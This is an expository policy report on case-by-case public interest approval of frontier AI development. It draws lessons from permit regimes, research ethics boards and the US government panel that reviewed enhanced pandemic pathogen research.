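# Case-by-Case Public Interest Approval of High-Risk AI Development

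## What it means to approve risky AI projects one at a time

Under case-by-case public interest approval, a dangerous project may go ahead only after a regulator has examined it individually and found that its expected benefit to the public justifies its risk. Governments already use this approach for new medicines and for some experiments on people and on dangerous pathogens. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and some AI companies have proposed similar treatment for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) quotes the scientist Gary Marcus asking a congressional hearing for an AI regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), one that would weigh risks against benefits before large-scale deployment.

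Case-by-case approval has three parts. First, a ban applies until the regulator lifts it for a given applicant. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as an agency's discretionary permission, reviewable by a court, to do something that a statute otherwise prohibits. Second, the applicant must produce evidence about the project, usually at its own expense. Third, the regulator applies the public interest test, weighing the project's benefits to society against its risks to society, and decides to permit the project, refuse it or permit it with conditions. A project can fail this test even if it is profitable, and it can pass despite carrying a real danger.

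Carpenter and Ezell use a closely related term, approval regulation, for a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests and then relies on the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling a product. Approval regulation need not involve a public interest test, since a regulator could refuse on safety grounds without considering the product's benefits. Firms follow the regulator's testing rules because they cannot win approval without the results, and they test more than they otherwise would because the regulator usually sets a higher bar than they would set for themselves. Most of the cost comes from the testing and very little from the agency's decision. Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator even when its current products sell well, because its future profits depend on molecules still awaiting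 approval. An AI developer that releases several models a year would be in much the same position.

### Other ways to control a dangerous activity

Under fixed rules, any firm that meets published requirements may proceed. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the US biosafety manual for laboratories, which sorts biological agents into levels and lists containment measures for each, down to the location of handwashing sinks. A laboratory complies by taking those measures, and the manual does not cover whether a given experiment is worth doing.

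A government can also license the company instead of the project. Banks in the European Union need a licence to operate, which supervisors can withdraw, but they do not ask permission for each loan. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) note in *Frontier AI Regulation* that an AI licence could cover either the activity or the entity. Under an entity licence, a regulator might review a developer's security and management once, then leave it free to train whatever models it likes.

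A duty to notify is weaker still. Biber and Ruhl describe notice-of-intent systems, common in US environmental law, in which a company tells the agency what it plans to do and may start unless the agency moves to stop it. They summarize the difference between notification and approval as "permitted until prohibited" against "prohibited until permitted". When an overworked agency fails to respond, the project goes ahead under notification but stays blocked under approval. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but it gave the government no veto and didn't require developers to wait for a reply.

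Liability lets an activity go ahead without prior approval. A surgeon operates without asking the state about each patient, and pays damages if a court later finds negligence. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) compares liability with prior authorisation and with powers to withdraw a product after release. It concludes that liability suits activities with small benefits to third parties, where it discourages excessive experimentation, but should be replaced where it would deter firms from activities with large benefits to third parties.

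Real regimes combine these tools. The FDA vetoes drugs, but it also inspects factories, orders further trials after approval and takes products off the market. Some proposals for AI would introduce the tools in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a sequence that starts with companies notifying the government of large training runs (the computations that produce a model), moves on to compulsory risk assessments, and could end with regulators approving particular runs in advance.

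### Judgement or rules

In *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow makes an economic case for leaving some decisions to judgement, parts of which other scholars had already made in the 1970s and 1980s. He distinguishes a rule, which gets its content before people act, from a standard, which gets its content afterwards, when an adjudicator looks at what they did. Rules cost more to write, because someone has to work out in advance, for example, which substances are hazardous and in what amounts, but they are then cheaper to follow and apply. They are therefore more worth writing for things that happen often. Kaplow's example is the disposal of dry-cleaning fluid, which thousands of small shops would otherwise each have to study. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, the study may cost more than it saves. Frontier training runs look more like the rare substance,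 because few companies can afford them and each new model differs from the last.

Licences complicate this argument, as Kaplow acknowledges. Applicants get an answer before they act whether the regulator uses a rule or a standard, so the timing matters less. The regulator must still choose whether to settle a question once for a whole class of cases or again for every applicant. Biber and Ruhl suggest that, by default, an agency should issue one general permit when an activity is low-risk and its instances are similar, and examine each case when the risk is high and the instances vary a great deal. They would relax this default for reasons such as the burden on small businesses, but they warn against doing so for one reason alone, especially politics.

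The other argument for judgement, and for AI probably the stronger one, is that regulators may not know enough to write specific rules. A legislator can require people to "drive at a reasonable speed" without knowing whether the safe limit is 50 or 70 miles per hour, but has to know this to set a numerical limit. Schuett and colleagues think regulators face a similar problem with frontier AI, because its risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and many safety practices are new. They think regulators are better placed to assess whether a company's practices are adequate than to prescribe them in detail. They add that a detailed rule written too early can invite gaming, and cite Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests. They recommend starting with broad principles under close supervision and moving towards rules as good practice settles. They take no position on whether to require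 licences, but their reasoning also applies to approval decisions.

Approving projects case by case makes the outcome harder to predict. A company planning a costly training run under a fixed rule can check beforehand whether the resulting model will qualify for release. Under a public interest test it has to guess, and some companies will drop projects that the regulator would have approved. Judging each case is also more expensive than applying a rule, and it leaves room for arbitrary or biased decisions. Precedent can restore some predictability, because later applicants can learn from the reasons given for earlier decisions. Kaplow describes precedent as the partial conversion of a standard into a rule. But an AI regulator might decide only a few cases a year, each about more capable models than the last, so its old decisions could become outdated before there were enough of them to provide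 much guidance.

### The decision rule

In the simplest version of case-by-case approval, the regulator should approve a project if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm and more tests would not be worth the delay. If a project has benefit *B* and one possible disaster, which has probability *p* and would cause harm *H*, the first condition is *B* > *p* × *H*. The project breaks even when *p* = *B*/*H*.

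An AI project worth $20 billion to society that could cause $10 trillion of harm breaks even if the probability of that harm is 1 in 500.

| Chance of the harm | Expected harm | Benefit minus expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | +$10 billion | Approve |
| 1 in 500 | $20 billion | 0 | Break-even |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | −$80 billion | Refuse |

The second condition can change the decision. Suppose the regulator is 90% confident that the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, but thinks there is a 10% possibility that it is 1 in 100. The average chance is 0.19%, the expected harm is $19 billion, and the project passes by $1 billion. Suppose also that a reliable test could reveal which figure is right. The regulator would approve the project if the risk were the lower figure and refuse it otherwise, for an expected gain of 90% of $10 billion, or $9 billion. That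 is $8 billion more than the expected gain from approving without the test. The regulator should therefore order the test if its price and the benefits lost to delay total less than $8 billion, even though the project would pass without it.

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models drug approval and other permits as an "optimal stopping" problem, in which the regulator keeps learning and must choose when to stop and decide. How long it should wait depends on whether it can undo a mistake. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* attributes the finding that irreversible decisions give waiting a value of its own to a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. Some information, however, appears only after the activity has begun. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger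 control*, study that situation, where a regulator can look again later but reversal is costly. The case for a long wait is weaker for a model that a developer runs on its own computers and can switch off if trouble appears than for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and whose copies the developer cannot recall.

This calculation requires numbers that nobody may have. If the true benefit is $10 billion instead of $20 billion, the break-even chance falls to 1 in 1,000. The applicant is often the main source for both the benefit estimate and the evidence on risk. For some AI dangers, it may be impossible to assign a probability. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator who can't assign one still needs something better than the most naive worst-case rule, under which imagining the end of the world is enough to justify the strictest possible response.

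A total in dollars also doesn't show who gains and who bears the losses. Shareholders and customers may collect most of the $20 billion while people who never use the model carry the risk. Liability alone could fail here because a developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, whatever damage it causes. If it captured the whole benefit, it would break even at a 1-in-50 chance of disaster, so it would go ahead with the 1-in-100 project that should be refused according to the table.

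Deciding one project at a time can also hide the combined risk. Ten independent projects, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, together have almost a 1-in-100 chance of at least one disaster. Each project would pass on its own, and all ten would pass together if judged by expected value. But a society that would pay a great deal to avoid any $10 trillion catastrophe might refuse the set.

A regulator can make two kinds of error: wrongful approval, which lets through a project that does net harm, and wrongful refusal, which blocks or delays one that would have done net good. Even a regulator that applied the rule perfectly would sometimes make both, since a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance occasionally happens. A stricter limit reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals. Requiring the chance of disaster to be below 1 in 5,000 would prevent some disasters, but it would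 also block the project in the table's top row, which is worth $10 billion on balance. Better tests can reduce both errors, but they delay good projects while they run.

### Where a gate could stand

Developers build a frontier model in stages. The first, and usually the most expensive, is the training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's parameters over weeks or months using vast amounts of text and other data. Further training then shapes how the model behaves and which tasks it does well. Staff and outside experts test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build biological weapons, and for ways around its safeguards. The company often uses the model in its own work, for instance to write code, before releasing it to the public (internal deployment). It may then release the model as a chatbot, through an API (a connection that lets other firms' software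 use the model while it stays on the developer's machines) or as open weights.

An approval gate is a point in this sequence where the developer needs permission to continue. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers gates before training, before the release of weights and before API access. A gate at release resembles drug approval and gives the regulator a finished model to test. But Anderljung and colleagues argue that it may come too late, since someone could steal a model before release and a developer could do much with a model it never releases. They point out that experimental aircraft in the US need a special certificate even for test flights. A gate before training would address these dangers, but the regulator would have to decide on a model that does not yet exist and whose abilities may surprise its makers.

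### Four criteria

Regimes of this kind can be compared on four criteria. One is consistency, which measures how far similar applications get similar decisions, regardless of who decides and who applies. AI companies do not currently achieve this among themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem how to let outsiders compare the levels of risk that different developers accept.

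A regulator is captured when its decisions are steered to serve the companies it regulates, or the politicians above it, instead of the public. Anderljung and colleagues expect the danger to grow when the regulator knows much less than the industry, and suggest, among other remedies, a waiting period before former officials may work for companies they oversaw. Capture is harder to prove than to allege, and Carpenter shows that large firms can do better than small ones under an approval regime even when nobody has captured the regulator. Biber and Ruhl suggest that incumbents might have an edge simply because paperwork and legal fees are largely fixed costs, and because a company that has won one permit has already learned how to win the next.

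Throughput is how many applications a regulator can decide in a given time, and how long each one waits. Individual permits limit throughput because every application requires its own evidence, negotiation and written order, and sometimes a court case. The remaining criterion, suitability for frontier AI, depends largely on whether tests can measure a model's dangers well enough to support a decision, and whether a regulator could detect a developer that proceeded without approval.

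## Research ethics boards: local committees that weigh risk against knowledge

In the United States, a doctor planning to test a new drug on patients, or a psychologist planning a federally funded experiment on volunteers, usually needs permission from an institutional review board (IRB). The board is a committee, often at the researcher's own university, that examines each study separately and decides whether its risks to participants are acceptable. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) oversees about 2,300 of these boards, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Other countries have similar committees, and some of the best evidence on how consistently such committees decide comes from England.

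The American system grew out of scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to see how the disease developed. In response, the Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Federal agencies later turned these into a shared regulation, the Common Rule.

### How a board decides

The researcher submits a study plan, the consent form, and anything else participants will see. Under the current Common Rule, reproduced in HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the study then takes one of three routes, depending mainly on its risk.

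Some studies are exempt, including anonymous surveys, ordinary classroom research, taste tests of wholesome food, and brief, harmless experiments in which adults agree to a task such as playing an online game. For some of these, a board member still checks that the researcher will protect participants' privacy.

Expedited review is for studies that pose no more than minimal risk and appear on a list kept by HHS. The chair or an experienced member, acting alone, can approve the study or ask for changes, but cannot refuse it. Only the full board can refuse a study, and it also reviews all riskier ones. A board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. At a full review, most members must attend, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favour.

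The board can approve a study only if it finds that the study meets every requirement on a list. The researcher must have minimised the risks, chosen participants fairly, arranged for informed consent and made adequate plans to protect privacy. Studies involving people who are easily pressured, such as prisoners or children, need extra safeguards. The requirement closest to a public interest test is that risks must be "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits, if any, to subjects" and to the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. A healthy volunteer who takes the first dose of a new drug gets no medical benefit, so the value of the knowledge has to justify the risk, and the rule gives no formula for comparing the two.

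Boards often ask for changes but rarely reject a study outright, according to *ESR* (2021), by Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, who designed a different kind of review for AI research at Stanford University. A board that rejects a study must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. University officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot overrule a rejection. Once a study is running, the researcher needs the board's approval for any change, except in an emergency. The board normally reviews riskier studies at least once a year until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains. It can suspend or end a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm.

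Boards can discuss less than the rule requires. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports on work by Lidz and colleagues, who documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but in half of the reviews they did not compare risks with benefits. Some members may have made the comparison privately while reading the file, but later applicants can't learn from a judgement that nobody voiced. Correcting a sentence in a form is easier than deciding how much risk a piece of knowledge is worth, and an AI regulator with the same two jobs might come to focus on the easier one.

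### Harm to people outside the study

When boards weigh a study's risks, the Common Rule bars them from counting harm that the findings might later cause. This exclusion covers the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge" that the study produces, such as effects on public policy. The clause was still in force in July 2026, according to the Justice Department's copy of the rule on the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

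The comparison is therefore lopsided. The importance of the knowledge counts in a study's favour, often because of what people will later do with it, but any harm they do with it doesn't count against the study. In the decision rule *B* > *p* × *H*, the benefit *B* can include benefits to the whole of society, while the harm *H* excludes harm caused when others apply the results.

There is a reasonable case for this limit. A local committee of doctors and lay members has no special ability to predict how society will use a discovery. Without the limit, a board could block a study of policing or drug policy because its members disliked the likely conclusions. Boards can also answer narrow questions more consistently.

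For AI, though, the clause excludes most of what a public interest test would cover. Suppose a developer recruits 100 volunteers to plan laboratory work with a new model, to find out whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. A board would consider the volunteers' consent, safety and privacy. It would not consider whether the developer should release the model, even though the danger to everyone else is the reason for the experiment.

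Ethics boards do not review most AI research. Bernstein and colleagues explain that the Common Rule covers research about people, so boards such as Stanford's consider studies of algorithms outside their remit. Even a study that uses data from people may not need review, because the rule exempts the reuse of identifiable information that is already public. Like AI research, experiments on dangerous pathogens can threaten people who took no part in them, and the US government reviews some of those experiments separately.

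### The same study before many boards

Ethics boards offer an unusually good way to measure consistency. A study run at many hospitals traditionally needed approval from each hospital's board, so researchers could compare how different boards handled the same plan.

*Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study* (McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues, 2003) surveyed the 42 centres in a genetic study of cystic fibrosis, and 31 replied. Their boards rated the study's risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it expedited review and 24 full review. They required between one and four consent forms, and ten did not require the researchers to get the agreement of the children taking part.

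Green and colleagues found an even wider spread in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). They submitted one observational study for review at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs sites. One site exempted it, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required full review and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took from 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286.

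*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed a study of hospital improvement through 14 boards. Twelve gave it expedited review and two held full meetings. Approval took 14 days on average, but the researchers at each site had already spent an average of 45 days getting their applications in. Patel and colleagues attribute those 45 days partly to unclear definitions and differing readings of the regulations. Counting only the time an application spends with the regulator can therefore miss much of the delay.

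In England, the Health Research Authority coordinates 67 research ethics committees and sometimes sends the same application to many of them as an internal audit. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed two of these exercises and a third in which researchers submitted a real trial to twelve committees without telling them it was a test. The last column of the table gives the chance that two participating committees, picked at random, would have reached the same outcome.

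| Study under review | Committees | Approved or asked for changes | Refused | Chance that two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 | 6 | 49% |
| Sleep boxes for newborn babies | 20 | 15 | 5 | 61% |
| Blood transfusion in premature babies | 12 | 9 | 3 | 59% |

For the herbal medicine study, then, an applicant had about an even chance of getting the same answer from a second committee. The committees differed even more in their reasons. Together they raised 130 different points about that study, but only eight of those points came from more than half of the committees. Trace and Kolstoe scored each committee by the share of its points that most other committees also raised. These shares averaged 0.23, 0.35 and 0.32 in the three exercises.

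Some of this disagreement may have arisen because committees in the two audits could not question the researchers, who might have settled some of their concerns. In the transfusion trial they could, and eight of the ten committees that had asked for a written response then approved the trial. The three committees that refused approval all objected to enrolling babies by default unless the parents opted out. A national authority could end this disagreement about principle by deciding once whether such trials may use opt-out consent. A rule would be harder to write for the many smaller points that only one or two committees noticed.

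The evidence gives little reason to think that the stricter boards protected people better. The boards in each comparison reviewed the same procedures, so the variation in strictness did not reflect differences in how dangerous the experiments were. McWilliams and colleagues concluded that this variation produced uneven protection as well as inefficiency. Green and colleagues found that two sites had insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants.

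Few studies have directly measured whether ethics boards protect research participants. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) examined 43 studies of American boards. The review found differences in how boards applied the regulations, how long they took and what they decided, but no study that evaluated whether the boards were effective. A later and broader review, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, covered 198 papers on research ethics committees. About three-quarters assessed administrative processes, and only seven studied research participants.

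Having many boards allows more studies to be reviewed. An English committee considers about six studies in a four-hour monthly meeting, or one every 40 minutes, so 67 committees can decide about 400 a month. But each committee adds another set of opinions about what is acceptable. A regulator with only a few frontier models to review could avoid this problem by using a single committee, although that committee might still change its standards from one year to the next.

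### One board for all the sites

To reduce duplication, the revised Common Rule requires US institutions that take part in the same study to rely on one board. The federal agency supporting the study chooses the board or accepts one proposed by the lead institution. The requirement does not apply where another law requires more than one review, or where the agency documents that a single board would be inappropriate.

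Having one board review a study for every hospital involved prevents boards from disagreeing about the same study, but two boards can still reach different decisions on similar studies. A careless review also now affects every hospital in the study instead of one.

The gain in speed is uncertain too. In *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, workshop participants who wanted more exceptions said that most institutions complete an expedited review in under two weeks, and that for such studies, arranging to rely on another institution's board is often more work than getting each site's approval. But specialists don't agree on which studies to exempt. In *Local context review by single institutional review boards*, a panel of 20 considered 13 types of study, and only non-clinical studies in which the sites do different things won even a slight majority for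 exemption. These opinions are about workload and suitability, and don't show whether research participants are any safer.

### Boards that charge for reviews

Some boards are independent businesses that charge for their reviews. A company that finds a board slow or strict can take its next study elsewhere, which gives the board a reason to please its clients. The Common Rule bars members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest, but this doesn't remove the whole board's dependence on fees. University boards also have a conflict of interest, because their members review studies by colleagues whose grants help support the institution.

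GAO tested the system undercover in 2008 and 2009. Its *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes how investigators invented companies and a medical device, and used counterfeit documents. They sent a fake study of the device to three independent boards. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that two boards rejected the study, but Coast IRB, a Colorado company, approved it. Applied Clinical Trials' *IRB Found Coasting Through* (2009) adds that Coast approved it unanimously.

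The FDA sent Coast a warning letter listing five serious violations. According to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*, the company suspended approvals of new studies, then decided to close, with about 300 active trials to hand over to other boards.

Coast complained that the government had deceived it with forged papers. This is a partial defence, because ethics boards generally rely on what applicants tell them and are not set up to investigate fraud. But the other two boards rejected the same study, which weakens that defence and also counts against the idea that a board that charges fees will approve anything. GAO tested only three boards, too few to show how common such failures are, and sent the study to no university boards for comparison. It found that Coast's review was careless but did not prove that Coast's need for clients was the cause.

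GAO returned to the subject in 2023 and found that university boards had reviewed most research on certain investigational drugs from 2012 to 2020, but the three senators who released its report were worried about commercial boards. In *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), Senator Elizabeth Warren's office described extensive privatization and consolidation, and said that private equity firms' takeover of boards had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight.

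Federal agencies inspect few of the boards. The HHS office responsible for protecting research participants carries out only three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, it would need more than 500 years to visit all 2,300 boards. BioPharm International's *IRBs Need More Monitoring* reports that the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, enough to reach 13% of the boards that review research on regulated drugs and devices.

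An inspector can check whether a board followed its procedures, but that doesn't establish whether the board protected anyone. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* quotes GAO's conclusion that the two agencies had not assessed the boards' effectiveness. HHS then asked its advisory committee on research participants (SACHRP) how to define and measure effectiveness. SACHRP (2023) approved a recommendation that October, 44 years after the Belmont Report.

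### Stanford's review of harm to society

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) covers the wider harms that boards are meant to leave aside under the Common Rule. Bernstein and colleagues set it up with a university institute that funds AI research and agreed not to release a grant until the researchers had completed the review. Other funders also ask about a project's effects on society, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that their criteria tend to mention only benefits, which gives applicants little reason to mention harms.

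Researchers submit a short statement with their grant application. They describe the risks to society, groups within it and the rest of the world, then explain what they will do about them. This explanation became necessary because early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely.

The institute first selects, on merit, the proposals it would like to fund. At least two academics then read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. The panel can recommend funding straight away or ask the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once. It may recommend refusal as a last resort, but the institute makes the final decision.

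In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. On 26 of the 35 small proposals, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

Some of the resulting commitments changed what the researchers would build. When the panel asked whether schools would use one team's AI tutors to replace teachers, the team agreed to design them for use with a teacher in the room. Another team was developing a way to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. The panel accepted the team's promise to explain the system's privacy protections in every paper about it. That might encourage good practice, but it would not stop an employer from building a version without the protections.

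Researchers liked the process. In a survey about the small grants, 58% of respondents said it had influenced the design of their project. All were willing to go through it again, though 37% of those who had not been asked for a response would do so only if required. In interviews covering 15 projects, four people could name a concrete change they had made.

These figures measure researchers' opinions of the review, and Bernstein and colleagues are cautious about attributing those opinions to any one cause. They had no earlier measure of attitudes, they received no survey response from a third of the projects, and a few people had applied for the grant partly because of the review. The panel consisted of Stanford faculty and had no members from the communities the research might affect. Since it supported every proposal, its record can't show whether it would have stopped a project whose harms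 outweighed its benefits.

One medical researcher complained that the panel had raised ethical concerns without helping the team judge how serious they were or whether the benefits outweighed them. The panel did consider risks in the context of possible benefits, but its main aim was to help researchers reduce harm. A regulator applying a public interest test would also have to decide whether the remaining harm was worth accepting.

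The panel had influence because the researchers needed the institute's money. A company that pays for its own training runs doesn't need that money. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a similar review before giving teams something they compete for, such as permission to hire. At a frontier AI developer, computing time might work even better, but the company would be reviewing itself.

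## Dangerous pathogen research: a government panel for a handful of projects

Some laboratories alter viruses and bacteria to learn how they might become more dangerous to people, hoping to recognise a threat before it appears in nature. But an altered germ could escape or be stolen, and cause the kind of pandemic that the researchers were trying to prevent. From 2017, a panel at HHS, the US health department, judged one project at a time whether the benefits to society justified the risks. Unlike an ethics board, the panel considered the danger to people outside the study. It is the closest existing match to case-by-case public interest approval, though it covered only research that HHS funded.

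### The pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Two studies published in 2012 showed that scientists could alter a bird flu virus so that it spread between mammals. In the summer of 2014, federal staff sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory by mistake, and others found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. That October, the government stopped funding experiments it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, identified 21 projects with such experiments.

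The pause lasted more than three years. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal committee of outside experts, concluded that a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need an extra review before funding. *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), asked departments to set up such reviews. HHS adopted its own version that December and said that doing so lifted the pause on its research.

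### How the panel decided

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), usually called P3CO, applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen is one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to seriously sicken or kill many of them. It counts as enhanced if someone has made it more transmissible or more virulent. The framework did not cover pathogens found in nature, surveillance, or vaccine development.

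Researchers applied for grants in the usual way. If independent reviewers judged the science good and the agency was considering funding the project, it decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. If so, the agency had to refer the project to the panel, with an analysis of risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks. The panel needed expertise in fields including biosafety, security, law, ethics and public health. Its chair told GAO that the members were HHS officials.

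A project had to meet eight criteria:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the risks.
4. No feasible and equally effective method would answer the same question with less risk.
5. The researcher and the institution have shown that they can work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
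6. The researchers are expected to communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows the government to manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The panel would recommend against funding a project that failed any one of these criteria, so a large benefit could not make up for a poorly run laboratory. The third criterion is a public interest test. The fourth goes beyond the rule *B* > *p* × *H*, because a project whose benefits exceed its expected harm still fails if researchers could learn the same thing from a safer experiment. The panel could also recommend approval on condition that the researchers changed certain experiments or added safeguards.

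The panel's advice did not bind anyone. The funding agency made the final decision and reported it to HHS and the White House.

The framework gave no method for comparing benefits with risks, and experts disagree about both. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports interviews with eight specialists. Four said that gain-of-function research of this kind had helped to produce vaccines and treatments, and four disagreed. One of those who disagreed argued that developers respond to diseases found in nature, so they have no practical use for a dangerous mutation found in a laboratory. Seven of the eight could not identify any outbreak that had definitely resulted from such research, while one considered it responsible for COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt". A panel can still reach a decision when estimates differ this much, but the decision will depend heavily on who its members are.

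### Four projects in seven years

The panel reviewed four projects before the government suspended this research in 2025. The results are in ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page kept by the HHS preparedness office that coordinated the panel.

| Year of referral | Subject | Panel's finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne spread of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | NIH released the money |
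| 2018 | Spread of bird flu viruses in mammals | Acceptable with changes | NIH released the money |
| 2019 | Network of influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded only the rest |
| 2024 | Not published | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded nothing |

GAO gave a different account of the third project in 2023, reporting that the panel found it acceptable with extra safeguards and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. In both accounts the dangerous part did not go ahead, but it is unclear whether the panel refused it or the researchers gave it up.

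Even these few projects moved slowly. NIH first funded the two bird flu projects in 2013. It redirected their money to other work after the 2014 pause, referred the projects to the panel in 2018 and released the funds in 2019. Most of the delay came from the years when the government had stopped the research but did not yet have a way to review it.

### Who decided what the panel saw

The panel could review only what a funding agency sent it. All four referrals came from NIH, whose allergy and infectious disease institute (NIAID) funds most of NIH's work on potential pandemic pathogens. NIAID therefore chose which projects it wanted to fund, decided which of them needed the panel's review, and made the final funding decision after that review.

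An institute in that position has a reason to refer too few projects, since a referral delays a project it already likes. NIAID's safeguard was to have a programme officer flag possible cases and a committee decide whether to refer them. GAO objected that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated", but did not list a lack of independence among the framework's failings. One expert told the auditors that some people might read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". HHS officials accepted that it was open to interpretation. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, although NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to refer projects if in doubt. GAO concluded that HHS could not be sure it was seeing every project it should, but did not conclude that NIH had hidden any.

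The definition also excluded some projects because too little was known about the pathogen. NIH funded work on bat coronaviruses by the EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit organisation. NIH officials told GAO that the framework did not cover this grant because nobody had shown that the newly found viruses could infect people, so they were not potential pandemic pathogens. The officials also did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to humans. Such a definition makes an unstudied hazard less likely to be reviewed than a familiar one. An AI regulator would create the same gap if it reviewed only models already known to have dangerous abilities.

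Some applicants may also have avoided the panel by changing their plans. When NIAID's committee found that a proposal needed review, the researchers could accept the review, remove the risky work or submit a new proposal. GAO doesn't say how many removed the risky work. If many did, the framework prevented dangerous research more often than its four cases suggest, and perhaps useful research too.

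For comparison, NIH told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 it supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the dangerous agents covered by its separate policies on dual-use research (research that others could misuse). Most of these probably did not need the panel's review, since an experiment on such an agent does not necessarily make it more likely to cause a pandemic. But officials had to decide which ones did, and they made far more of these decisions than the panel made of its own.

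### What a small caseload solves

A panel with four cases in seven years can give each one as much time as it needs. It is also the only board reviewing them, whereas in ordinary ethics review a second board can disagree with the first.

Four decisions are too few to create useful precedents, however, especially when HHS keeps the details of unfunded proposals private. A virologist planning an experiment could read about the two approvals but could not find out exactly why the other two projects were unacceptable. The numbers also don't show whether the panel was consistent, too strict or too lenient. Approving half the projects would be reasonable if half were worth the risk, but nobody outside the panel has the information to check.

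Consistency is mainly a concern at the referral stage, where many officials make many quick judgements. Nobody appears to have tested it by giving different staff the same pathogen proposals, in the way the Health Research Authority tested England's ethics committees.

### Secrecy and private money

HHS did not publish the panel's members or explain how it applied the eight criteria. Officials told GAO that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. The officials also wanted to protect applicants' ideas and allow frank discussion. These are good reasons to withhold names and some technical details, but HHS could have described the members' qualifications without identifying anyone. GAO said the secrecy had prevented it from judging whether the panel had the right expertise. The advisory board thought the expertise seemed appropriate, but wanted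 more openness so that the public could trust the process (NSABB, 2023). In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and publish more about the reviews, but HHS had done neither by December 2025.

The framework did not apply to privately funded research. White House officials told GAO that when they wrote the guidance, they understood that federal money supported most of this work, but they could not say how much was privately funded. In 2016, NSABB had recommended that the government look for ways to oversee such research regardless of who funded it.

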